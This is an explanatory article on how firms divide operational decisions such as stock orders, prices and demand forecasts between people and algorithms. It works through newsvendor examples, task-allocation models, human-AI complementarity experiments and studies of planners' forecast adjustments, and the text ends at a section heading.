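# Dividing operational decisions between people and algorithms

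## What does it mean to divide an operational decision between people and an algorithm?

Operational decisions are the frequent, repeated choices involved in running a business, such as how much yoghurt a store orders tonight, what a hotel charges for a room next Tuesday, who works the Saturday shift, or which box a packer picks for a parcel. Each is small, but a firm makes thousands of them, often one for every product in every location. Computers have helped for decades, mostly by applying calculation rules from operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and logistics. Newer systems forecast demand with machine learning, in which a program fits its predictions to past data, and some place orders or set prices with no person involved. Firms therefore have to decide which of these choices an algorithm makes, which a person makes, and how to combine the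 two when both contribute.

Operational decisions are much easier to study than most of what managers do because they are repeated. When a company merges with a rival, nobody can observe how the alternative would have turned out. But a store orders milk every day, so within a week the firm knows what sold, what staff threw away and what that cost. It can also try one ordering method in half its stores and another in the rest. Once a shelf is empty, though, sales records no longer show demand, so a firm that orders too little can mistake its own shortage for weak interest in the product.

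### One order, from data to delivery

When a store reorders a single product, the system gathers past sales, the stock on hand, deliveries already on their way, and information such as promotions, weather and season. A forecasting model uses these to predict demand for the period the order has to cover. A second calculation turns the prediction into an order quantity, often with an OR heuristic (a calculation rule from operations research) such as the order-up-to rule, in which the firm sets a target stock level, subtracts what the store holds and has on order, and orders the difference. The system rounds the result to whole cases. Once the delivery arrives, staff fill the shelf, and the next day's sales go back into the data. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* (Cohen, Dai, Perakis and colleagues, 2026), a joint statement by researchers and practitioners, describes forecasting and then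 optimising as long-established practice, and order-up-to rules as still the workhorses of inventory control.

A person can intervene at any point in the chain. Someone can correct a stock count that theft has made wrong, raise the forecast, or change the target level. A manager can also change the final quantity, which is an override, meaning a person's change to a decision that an algorithm has made or recommended. Which of these the firm allows matters because a corrected count improves every later order, whereas an override fixes only tonight's order and leaves the count wrong.

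Some of these changes have no effect. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a product that ships in cases of 24, where the store needs three cases whether predicted demand is 63.5 or 65.3 units. Some newer methods train the forecasting model directly on the cost of the resulting decisions, so its output may no longer reflect demand accurately. Others go straight from data to a plan, so a manager who used to add 30 to the forecast may no longer have a forecast to adjust.

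### The newsvendor problem

The newsvendor problem, the simplest ordering problem with an exact answer, is named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose a store buys a product at 6, sells it at 10, and clears whatever is left at the end of the period for 4. Ordering one unit too few costs the store the 10 − 6 = 4 profit it would have made, while ordering one too many costs it 6 − 4 = 2.

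Now consider whether to add one more unit to the order. If demand turns out high enough, that unit earns 4; if not, it loses 2. Adding it pays as long as 4 times the chance of selling it exceeds 2 times the chance of being stuck with it. The two sides balance when the probability of meeting all demand reaches

critical fractile = shortage cost / (shortage cost + leftover cost) = 4 / (4 + 2) = 2/3.

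The store should therefore plan to run out in one period out of three. If demand follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, two thirds of the distribution lies below the point 0.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the best order is 100 + 0.43 × 20, or about 109.

The forecast and the order are different numbers. A manager who cuts the order from 109 to 100 to match the forecast lowers expected profit by about 4, from 356. If the two costs were swapped, the critical fractile would be one third and the best order about 91, with the same forecast.

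Suppose next that the manager has private information. She knows that a street festival will bring about 30 extra sales, and the system's data don't include it. Average demand is now 130, and if the uncertainty around it stays the same, the best order also rises by 30 units, to about 139. Given the true demand, the algorithm's order of 109 would earn 427 on average and the manager's order of 139 would earn 476, so her information is worth about 49 on that order.

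The same change can also lose money. If the festival draws nobody and she orders 139, expected profit falls from 356 to 321. If she can only choose between 109 and 139, acting on her tip pays only if it is right a little over 40 per cent of the time, though when she is unsure, an order between the two does better. She also loses about 35 if the festival was already in the system's calendar and she adds her 30 units to an order that allowed for it. If the product comes in cases of 24, the best order is five cases without the festival and six with it, which cuts the value of her knowledge from 49 to about 19.

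Real managers know many things like this. Hosseini Dolatabad, in *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era*, mentions rising political tension near a supplier and which employees work well together.

### Three arrangements, and the difference between control and oversight

The festival order could be decided in three ways. Under automation, the algorithm sends 109 to the supplier and no person acts on that order. Under a human-led decision, the manager picks a number without algorithmic advice. Under augmentation, the manager and the algorithm both contribute to the same order. *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (Raisch and Krakowski, 2021) makes a similar distinction between automation, in which machines take over a task, and augmentation, in which people work closely with machines on it. *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and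 Gupta, 2025) treats the choice among such arrangements as a problem of allocating tasks, and the next section discusses its model.

Augmentation can take quite different forms, which require different things of the manager and can go wrong in different ways. She might see the algorithm's figure of 109 and change it to 139. She might type "festival, plus 30" into the system and let it work out the order. Or she might write down her own figure before looking at the algorithm's.

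Firms that automate decisions still have people involved, and much confusion comes from treating that involvement as augmentation. A person who approves or changes each order controls the decisions. A person who oversees the system sets its cost figures and service targets, watches for strange patterns across thousands of orders, and steps in when something breaks, but does not act on ordinary orders. Those orders remain automated, even though a named planner is responsible for them. When the system flags an unusual order and the planner changes it, that one order is augmented.

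Cohen and colleagues, drawing on Boute and Van Mieghem (2021), expect inventory control to be split this way. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns an ordering policy by trial and error, would take over stable and repetitive replenishment, while planners would oversee the system, handle exceptions and make the strategic trade-offs. Scale is one reason to think they are right. One equipment manufacturer they describe distributes more than 50,000 SKUs (stock-keeping units, the products a firm counts separately), and a planner who spent a minute on each would need more than a hundred eight-hour days to review them all once.

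Automation with oversight has its own weaknesses. Automated replenishment works well in steady conditions but poorly in disruptions such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and a model can get worse without anyone noticing as buying patterns drift away from its training data. A more ordinary weakness is that local knowledge may not reach the person overseeing the orders. In the festival example, the head-office planner, who watches 50,000 products, doesn't know about the festival, and the store manager, who does, no longer handles the order. Unless the firm gives her a way to pass the news on, automation with oversight loses the 49.

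### Fitts's lists and the levels of automation

People were debating how to divide work with machines long before computers ordered stock for grocery stores. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control in which he and nine co-authors compared people with the machines of their day. They judged people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. They judged machines better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively and computing, and doing many things at once.

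Read literally, the Fitts list gives a rule: automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. But the report warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do, and much of the human column is now out of date. It includes induction, for example, yet finding new relationships in masses of data is now the standard job of a machine-learning forecast. A more durable idea in the report is that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, close to where the information arises. Some seventy years later, the same reasoning supports leaving the festival decision to the store manager. The report also called people poor monitors of automatic equipment, because long inactivity makes them inattentive, and recommended that machines monitor people instead. This is a problem for any plan to automate ordering and have a planner watch over it.

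Researchers have criticised the list ever since, as de Winter and Dodou (2011) recount in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. "Function allocation" is the engineering term for deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. Critics objected that the list is static, ignores the organisation around the task, and compares people with machines instead of looking at how they work together. Dekker and Woods went furthest in 2002, rejecting the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, since each new piece of automation changes what the people around it do. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory that captures the main pattern, that firms automate a function when the machine performs it better. That seems a fair account of what firms do, but it is too coarse for a single order, because the algorithm may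 compute the quantity better while the manager knows more about that day.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task more finely, into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the store, the till and the stock system acquire the information, the forecast analyses it, the order rule selects a quantity, and the link to the supplier carries it out. A firm can fully automate the first, second and fourth stages but have a manager confirm the quantity. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a 2026 review of software that checks patients' medicine lists, still sorts its tasks by these stages.

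### Measuring whether the combination helps

A firm that lets managers change orders wants to know whether it earns more that way. The right comparison is with the better of the two parties working alone:

complementarity = team performance − the better of (human alone, AI alone).

The newsvendor store shows why the "better of" matters. Suppose one order in ten is for a day when a local event adds 30 sales, and that the manager always knows about the event but the algorithm's data never include it. The manager dislikes leftovers and, when she decides alone, orders 90 on ordinary days and 120 on event days. The expected profits per order are as follows.

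| Who sets the order | Ordinary day | Event day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 336 | 456 | 348 |
| Algorithm alone | 356 | 427 | 363 |
| Algorithm on ordinary days, manager on event days | 356 | 456 | 366 |
| Algorithm, and the manager adds 30 on event days | 356 | 476 | 368 |
| The same, but she also adds 30 on one ordinary day in five | 349 | 476 | 362 |

In the bottom row the manager earns 14 more with the algorithm than without it, but complementarity is 362 − 363 = −1. The firm would do slightly better to send the algorithm's orders straight to the supplier, because the manager's unnecessary additions on ordinary days cost slightly more than she gains on event days. A firm that compared only before and after would miss this and call the project a success.

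The rows above it show two sources of gain. Giving each kind of day to whichever party handles it better adds 3, which is between-task complementarity. Combining the algorithm's steadier order with the manager's 30 units on the event day adds another 2. This is within-task complementarity, because on those days the pair does better than either one alone (476 against 456 and 427). *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) credits Hemmer and colleagues with naming the two conditions that make such gains possible, a difference in information and a difference in capability, and the store has both.

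*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property, present when the team's error is lower than either party's alone, but a firm that has to pay for the manager's time also needs to know the size of the gain. The benchmark also depends on whether losses are averaged before or after picking the better party. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a definition by Donahue and colleagues that averages each party's losses over all kinds of cases before picking the better party, which gives the 363 here. Picking the better party for each kind of day would make the benchmark 366, and the split in the third row would then show no gain.

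The word "augmentation" is also confusing because some researchers use it for a result rather than a way of dividing work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "human augmentation" when a person with AI outperforms the person alone, and "synergy" only when the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Experiments often find augmentation without synergy. The same work reports a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combinations outperformed people working alone but did significantly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

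Whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone depends a lot on how far apart their performance is to begin with. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* (Bansal et al., 2020) pointed out that earlier studies had found gains from AI explanations only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team. Its own experiments, with more than 1,500 participants, used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Every kind of team beat both of its members, although explanations did not help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence. In the pooled experiments, collaboration also helped more when people started out ahead, and human involvement frequently made the result worse when the AI was already better. The pooled experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, so the AI probably starts out ahead on more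 tasks now.

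## How can a firm work out which decisions to automate, share or leave to people?

The festival store was easy to analyse because the example supplied every profit. A real firm has too few people to look at every decision, and at best a rough idea of how well its staff and its algorithm do on each kind of decision. Fügener and colleagues model such a firm, which has a set of judgment tasks, an AI and a fixed amount of human time, and wants to get as many tasks right as possible.

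### The model and its two thresholds

Every task in the model has a right answer. The AI gets a given task right with probability A, and a person working alone gets it right with probability H. Augmentation here means that the person sees the AI's answer and then decides, so the result also depends on how she uses advice. When she would have been wrong and the AI is right, she switches to the AI's answer with probability r. When she would have been right and the AI is wrong, she gives up her own answer with probability m. Together these give

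augmented accuracy = A × [H + r(1 − H)] + (1 − A) × H(1 − m).

If A and H are both 0.80, r is 0.7 and m is 0.2, the pair gets 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.64 = 0.88 of such tasks right. The formula assumes that the person's mistakes and the AI's are independent within a task. This somewhat overstates the benefit of pairing them if they tend to make the same mistakes, such as misreading the same smudged label.

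Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, the online appendix to the article, derive when each arrangement wins. The rule uses odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 80 per cent accuracy is odds of 4. Let R be the AI's odds divided by the person's. Then

- augmentation beats the person alone when R is above m / r;
- automation beats augmentation when R is above (1 − m) / (1 − r).

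With r = 0.7 and m = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.29 and 2.67. For a person who is right 80 per cent of the time, sharing the task is best when the AI's accuracy is between about 53 and 91 per cent. Below that range it is best for her to work alone, and above it, for the firm to automate. If she took bad advice as readily as good (r = m), both thresholds would equal 1 and sharing would never be best. Augmentation therefore depends on people's ability to tell good advice from bad, which is the model's measure of within-task complementarity. The better they are at this, the further apart the thresholds are and the more tasks are best shared.

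More between-task complementarity means more automation and less sharing, because it weakens the link between people's accuracy, H, and the AI's accuracy, A. When it is low, people and the AI struggle with the same tasks, and the appendix uses H = 0.1 + 0.8A. When it is high, H barely depends on A, and the appendix uses H = 0.4 + 0.2A. If r = 2/3 and m = 1/3, the thresholds for R are 2 and 1/2. With low complementarity, a person gets a task right 70 per cent of the time when the AI gets it right 75 per cent of the time, so R is 1.3 and the firm should share the task. With high complementarity, the person gets the same task right only 55 per cent of the time, so R is 2.5 and the firm should automate it. A task that the AI gets right only 25 per cent of the time should be shared when complementarity is low and left to the person when it is high.

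The comparison so far leaves out the value of people's time. In the full framework, a person freed from an easy task can work on another one or join several others on a hard one, which favours more automation. On the first line above, people never beat the AI by more than 10 points. If freeing a person is worth 10 points elsewhere, leaving a task to people alone is never better than automating it, and sharing is better only where people are more than twice as likely to take good advice as bad.

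### The image data

To test the framework, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta used an experiment from August 2019 in which people recruited online sorted 100 photographs into ten categories each, such as breeds of dog. One group of 146 worked alone, and another of 160 saw the answers of a 2016 image classifier, which got 77 of the 100 right. The classifier gives a certainty score for each image. The appendix fits straight lines to the results, and three points on those lines show the pattern.

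| Classifier's certainty | AI alone | One person alone | One person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 73% | 94% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 66% | 76% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 53% | 46% |

The AI should handle the first kind of image alone, a person with AI advice the second, and a person without it the third. With enough human time for one person per image, the best split automated the 64 easiest images, gave the next 16 to one person with AI advice, and gave each of the 20 hardest to four or five people without it. On the fitted lines, at a certainty of 0.30, five people without the AI reach about 71 per cent accuracy, while five people with it reach only 46 per cent, probably because the same wrong suggestion misleads all of them.

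The gains over having one person handle each image alone, measured in percentage points, depended heavily on which part of the data Fügener, Walzner and Gupta used.

| Data | AI on every image | One person with AI on every image | The framework's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 8.9 | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| Low between-task complementarity | 9.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| High between-task complementarity | 8.3 | 15.1 | 24.0 |
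| AI weaker than people | −8.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| AI much stronger than people | 25.9 | 21.5 | 25.6 |

In the second and last rows, the split did slightly worse than plain automation. The framework uses estimated accuracies to divide the decisions, and when splitting offers little gain, errors in those estimates can outweigh it. The last row matters most today because image classifiers have improved a great deal since 2016.

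In the first row, 16.9 of the 19.5 points came from replacing people with the AI on some images and 3.0 from moving people's time to other images. The AI's advice reduced the total by 0.4, so the gain came from dividing the work. These figures also come from a simulation that combined the answers of people who had worked alone or with the AI throughout. Nobody worked under the split, and people who receive only hard images might tire or behave differently.

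### Three hundred decisions and time for half of them

In an invented example, a firm faces 100 easy, 100 moderate and 100 hard decisions, and knows how many of each its AI, its staff and the two working together would get right.

| Class | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98 | 95 | 97 |
| Middle | 80 | 80 | 88 |
| Hard | 50 | 70 | 68 |

Staff have time for 150 decisions, and each takes equally long with or without the AI. If the AI does everything, the firm gets 98 + 80 + 50 = 228 right. From there, the question is where a unit of human time adds most. On an easy decision it adds nothing, since a person can only lower the score. On a middle decision, sharing adds 0.08 correct answers. On a hard one, a person alone adds 0.20. So the firm gives the first 100 units to the hard class and the remaining 50 to half of the middle class, where the pair gets 44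 right and the AI gets 40 of the other 50:

98 + (44 + 40) + 70 = 252.

If people instead checked all 300 decisions with the AI, the firm would get 97 + 88 + 68 = 253 right, which is one more correct answer for twice the human time. With time for 200 decisions, the firm could share the whole middle class and get 256 right, and more time would not improve the result. These figures assume that checking the AI's answer takes as long as deciding from scratch. If it took half as long, 150 units of time would be enough to get 256 right.

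Some mistakes in the table do much more harm than others. If people working with the AI on middle decisions get 78 right instead of 88, the firm's split gives 247 correct decisions, one fewer than if it had automated all the middle decisions. But if a software update lifts the AI from 50 to 75 on the hard class, the firm still gets 252 when it could get 98 + 88 + 75 = 261 by automating the hard decisions and sharing all the middle ones. It won't discover this from its results, because people make every hard decision and nobody looks at the AI's answers. With little extra work, the firm can check for such mistakes by recording what the AI would have done on the decisions that people make, and by having people decide a few of the automated ones without seeing the AI's answer.

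The firm may also be unable to tell which class a decision belongs to. If it shared 150 decisions picked at random, it would expect 240.5 correct answers. Knowing the class therefore adds 11.5 correct answers here, about half of what the human time adds.

Large gaps in accuracy also take fewer decisions to detect. A test with the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference needs about 90 decisions in each group to tell 50 per cent accuracy from 70, but about 8,400 to tell 68 from 70. A firm can usually skip a test for such a small gap, since choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal options loses little.

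### Who should do the sorting

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, studied whether people or the AI should decide who handles each task. Their first experiment, detailed in the 2019 working paper *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, ran in August 2018 with 449 people and the same classifier. People alone got 71.7 per cent of the images right, and the AI alone got 77.0 per cent. People who could hand an image to the AI without seeing its answer got 74.0 per cent, which was not significantly better than people alone and was worse than the AI alone.

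When the AI decided which images to pass to a person, accuracy rose to 87.0 per cent. It passed on an image if its certainty was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone. Only 3 of the 146 human-AI pairs did worse than the AI by itself. Choosing correctly between the person and the AI for every image would have given 89.9 per cent, so this simple rule achieved most of what was possible.

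People delegated poorly to the AI because they misjudged their own ability, not because they disliked the AI. In a second experiment, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues told some participants to keep an image only if they felt certain, and automatically handed over every image that other participants were uncertain about. Both groups used the AI much more, and both ended up about as accurate as the AI alone. On images that fewer than 70 per cent of people could classify, how often people handed over an image was unrelated to how hard it was. *Enhancing AI Use*, a later study of what information helps people delegate, distinguishes delegating too seldom from delegating the wrong tasks, and a firm can look for both errors in its own records.

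The AI's advantage here came from a reliable certainty score, which averaged 0.769 against an actual accuracy of 0.77. A forecasting system whose uncertainty estimates are too narrow would keep orders it should hand over. It also cannot sort orders by factors missing from its data, so it would rate the festival order as routine.

### Predicting how people will respond before choosing a design

A table of accuracies can also mislead because people change their behaviour when the design changes. They may work less hard if they can see a confident AI prediction, or grow more careful if they know only doubtful cases reach them. There are too many possible designs for a firm to test them all. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose measuring one curve and working out the rest from it. Economists call such a quantity a sufficient statistic, because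 once a firm knows it, other details of behaviour no longer affect the choice of design.

The curve is for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a statement is true. It needs an AI that gives a calibrated probability, meaning that of all the statements it rates 70 per cent likely to be true, 70 per cent are. The designers show people this probability, x, and record how often they then answer correctly. The result is V(x). Without any person, the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, and the design follows by comparison:

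1. Where V(x) is lower than the AI's own accuracy, automate.
2. Where it is higher, give the case to a person.
3. If the curve is bowl-shaped (convex), show the person the exact probability, because blurring ratings of 0.3 and 0.7 into "about 0.5" can only lower average accuracy. If the curve bulges upwards somewhere, hiding some of the detail can help.
4. Weight the result by how often each x occurs, which predicts the accuracy of the whole design before anyone tries it.

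In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people check 30 factual statements each, using probabilities from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model without internet access. When GPT-4o gave a statement a 0.5 probability of being true, people were right 62 per cent of the time and the AI 50 per cent. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had copied it, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. People and the AI were equally accurate at probabilities of 0.33 and 0.69, so the best design automated every decision outside that range.

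In September 2024 they tested five designs on 2,000 new people.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI ratings, no automation | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People with AI ratings, no automation | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People with a rating in three coarse bands, no automation | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Confident cases automated, people see the rating on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
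| Confident cases automated, people see no rating on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points. Automating the confident cases also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, while accuracy went up. The AI's rating barely helped people who were working on only the doubtful cases. In the image data, too, nearly all of the gain came from dividing the work rather than from advice.

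The method assumes that people respond only to the probability the AI states, regardless of how the AI words it or which cases it has already handled. The largest prediction error, in the first row, probably arose because statements on which the AI was confident were also slightly easier for people. Still, the curve predicted accuracy much better than figures from people working alone. Those figures would have predicted 61 per cent accuracy on statements in the "likely false" band, but people who saw the AI's rating reached 73 per cent, exactly as V had predicted.

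A firm can also reuse the curve when the AI improves. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues applied the curve they had measured two years earlier to ratings from GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, a leading model in mid-2026. The share of statements that should go to people fell from 45.5 to 13.9 per cent, and the gain from involving people fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. This assumes that people treat the same rating, say 0.6, from the new model as they did from the old one. If that holds, the firm doesn't need to rerun the human experiment for each release.

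### When people cannot tell apart the cases that the AI can

So far the AI has done the sorting. Often a person does it instead, handing tasks over completely and never reviewing the results. She can sort only by what she can see, and *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows that this changes which algorithm the firm should build. Its main example is a grid of numbers, which can be read as a store's orders. Suppose the manager knows which of four kinds of day it is but not the sales pattern, while the algorithm has data on the sales pattern but not on the kind of day. Each cell gives the right number of extra units to order for one combination of the two.

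| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Pattern 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day type A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Day type B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Day type C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Day type D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| *General-purpose algorithm orders* | 14 | 12 | 40 | 10 |
| *Algorithm built for A, B and D orders* | 5.3 | 2.7 | 40 | 0 |

The loss on an order is the square of the error. The general-purpose algorithm orders the average of each column, which is the best it can do if it has to handle every day. The manager compares losses for each type of day, keeps C, where her order of 40 is always right, and hands over the other three. The team's average loss is 54.5. But the algorithm's orders are too high because its averages include type C days, which it never handles. If the designer averages only over A, B and D, the manager still hands over the same days and the team's average loss falls to 5.3.

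Used alone every day, the second algorithm would lose about 268 on average, against 202 for the general-purpose one. A firm that compared standalone forecasts would therefore choose the wrong ordering system. Greenwood and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how large the gap between the two teams can be.

To find the best algorithm, a firm has to choose which kinds of day the algorithm should handle well, and the number of possible choices grows very quickly with the number of kinds. If P and NP differ, as computer scientists conjecture, no efficient method exists for the general problem. Efficient methods do exist when the person's information is independent of the algorithm's and the right action is the sum of two parts, one depending on what the person sees and the other on what the algorithm sees. For example, a festival might add 30 units to the right order whatever the season.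 In practice, a firm might see which orders managers hand over to the algorithm, retrain it on those, and repeat. This process always settles, though sometimes on an inferior design. In simulations of additive problems, it came close to the best design as the number of features grew.

The model depends mainly on the assumption that the manager knows, for each kind of day, whether she or the algorithm does better. The people in the image experiments didn't know this about themselves. Managers who see the results of their orders for years may learn it, but a firm should check before it builds an algorithm around their choices. The model also assumes that the manager can't pass information to the algorithm. If she can type "festival, plus 30" into the system, the firm should let her, because in the newsvendor store this earned more than letting her choose the order herself.

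### From images to orders and prices

Deciding what to order or charge differs from judging whether a photograph shows a poodle in three ways, each of which changes how a firm can use the framework. These decisions have no clear right or wrong answer, their results aren't known at once, and one decision affects the next.

Leaving hard tasks to people is the part most likely to fail. It worked on the images because people's accuracy fell much less than the AI's as the images got harder. A product with erratic demand is hard for the algorithm, but it is usually just as hard for the manager, because nobody can predict the randomness. This matches the low row of the image data, where splitting the work gained nothing over automation. So a wide forecast range is a poor reason to send an order to a manager. A better reason is that she can see something the algorithm can't, such as roadworks outside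 the store. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) tests this kind of advantage on a task closer to pricing, in which people estimate house prices with a photograph that the AI lacks. When the manager and the algorithm study the same sales history, a second opinion adds less than it seems to. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who overlook this overlap and treat the AI's recommendation as new evidence, as the manager does when she counts the festival twice.

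Errors also differ in cost, which is the easiest difference to handle because the firm can count money instead of correct answers. Suppose a wrong decision in the three-class example costs 10 in the middle class and 2 in the hard class. An hour of human time then saves twice as much on middle decisions as on hard ones. The original split saves 80 compared with automating everything, while giving the whole middle class to people first saves 100. Agarwal and colleagues' curve can also record profit instead of accuracy, as long as the firm can measure it. But an order quantity can take hundreds of values, whereas a statement is only true or false, so the firm would have to measure a far more complicated function.

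Delayed results make prices harder to evaluate than orders. The firm learns the result of an order within a few days, and if the product did not sell out, it knows demand and can work out what any other order would have earned. It can therefore compare the algorithm's rejected order with the manager's without a live test. It can't do this with prices, because a lower price would have changed demand, and the firm sees sales only at the price it charged. To learn whether the manager or the algorithm prices better, it has to let each set prices in comparable places. Such tests take longer when the events being studied are rare. A single store with ten event days a year would need 18 years to collect 90 for each arm of a test, but a chain of 200 such stores has 2,000 event days every year.

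The image framework and the fact-checking method both assume that tasks are separate, which is wrong when decisions affect one another. If a store has surplus batteries tonight, its best order for tomorrow is smaller. A manager who raises one order may take truck space that another product needed. If the algorithm prices the small pack of coffee and a person prices the large one, the large pack can end up costing more per gram, even though each price looked sensible alone. In such cases, the firm should allocate decisions in groups, such as all those for a product family or a store's whole delivery, instead of one by one.

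Michelle Vaccaro, who led the 2024 meta-analysis, told MIT Sloan that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have. She recommended randomised experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. To test orders and prices this way, a firm would assign whole stores to each arrangement for long enough that surplus stock and shoppers' reactions show up in the results.

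## When does human judgment improve a demand forecast?

In most supply-chain companies, a program forecasts demand for each product and planners then change the forecasts they disagree with. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied whether these changes make forecasts more accurate, using records from four companies in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of household cleaning products and a retailer. The changes improved accuracy on average at the three manufacturers but not at the retailer. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, and small ones often reduced it.

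*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the working-paper version, gives detailed figures for 66,068 forecasts covering 1,536 SKUs, nearly all from 2004 and 2005. The forecasting systems were simple, mostly variants of exponential smoothing, which projects an average of past sales weighted towards the most recent. The manufacturers forecast one month ahead and the retailer one week ahead. Planners changed between 61 and 92 per cent of the forecasts at each manufacturer but only about one in ten at the retailer, where four people had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week. The errors below are the gap between forecast and actual demand, as a percentage of actual demand.

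| Planners' change | Forecasts | Average error, before and after | Median error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

Lowering a forecast helped in both groups. When the manufacturers' planners raised one, the median error fell slightly but the average rose by more than 10 percentage points, so a minority of bad increases caused most of the added error. The measure exaggerates this somewhat, because the error can't exceed 100 per cent when a forecast is too low but has no limit when it is too high.

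*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that the manufacturers' planners gained an average of 3.6 points on the 7,405 forecasts they changed. A ban on upward changes would have raised that average to about 9 points. The paper's estimate is more than 20, but that is the average gain on the downward changes alone. Fildes and Goodwin thought a ban unrealistic for most companies, since someone has to allow for upcoming promotions.

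### How far a planner can move a forecast before doing harm

Suppose the system forecasts 100 units and the store sells 120. A planner who raises the forecast improves it as long as she adds less than 40 units, which is twice the necessary correction. Any reduction makes it worse.

A similar rule holds on average. Let d be the planner's change and e the change that would have made the forecast exactly right. After her change, the average squared error is

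average of (e − d)² = average of e² − 2 × average of (e × d) + average of d².

Planners' adjustments reduce a forecast's mean squared error only if the average of e × d is more than half the average of d², where e is demand minus the system's forecast and d is the planners' adjustment. Roughly speaking, demand has to differ from the system's forecast in the direction the planners expect, and by more than half as much as they expect. If they add 30 units and demand averages 20 above the system's forecast, the adjustment helps. If demand averages only 10 above, the adjustment makes the forecast worse. A firm that keeps the original forecasts can check this from its own records.

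At the manufacturers, 34 per cent of upward changes went in the wrong direction and raised the error by 44 points on average. Another 32 per cent went the right way but too far, which raised it by only 8 points. The remaining 34 per cent went the right way but not far enough, which always reduces the error. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, reinforced by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They considered whether planners had expected promotions to work sooner than they did, but found no evidence of this.

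The manufacturers' planners were less reliable when they made small changes than when they made large ones. When they made a smaller-than-typical upward change, they got the direction right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for larger ones. For downward changes the figures were 63 and 79 per cent. Fildes and Goodwin think that planners made many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job, or to hedge when their information was unreliable. People also readily invent explanations for random movements in a sales graph. Senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so planners tend to make one only when they have good reason to.

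This doesn't mean planners should make bigger changes. In these records, the size of a change reflected how good the planner's information was. If a firm banned changes below 20 per cent, planners might turn their 10 per cent changes into 20 per cent ones. Large changes also overshot more, even though they were more often in the right direction.

The retailer's upward changes look terrible partly because, as Fildes and Goodwin learned, its staff were often estimating a level that demand would rarely exceed, so that the shelves would stay full. In the newsvendor store, they might enter about 109 when expected demand is 100. That may be a sensible order, but it is a poor forecast, and a system that adds its own safety margin to it will order too much. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov have since studied this tendency in a laboratory (*Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*).

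The retailer's system also produced poor forecasts. Repeating the previous week's sales was more accurate than either the system's forecasts or the planners' final ones. Some of the planners' work may therefore have been correcting a poor forecast, and a good forecast needs less correction.

### An experiment with a neural network and fifteen planners

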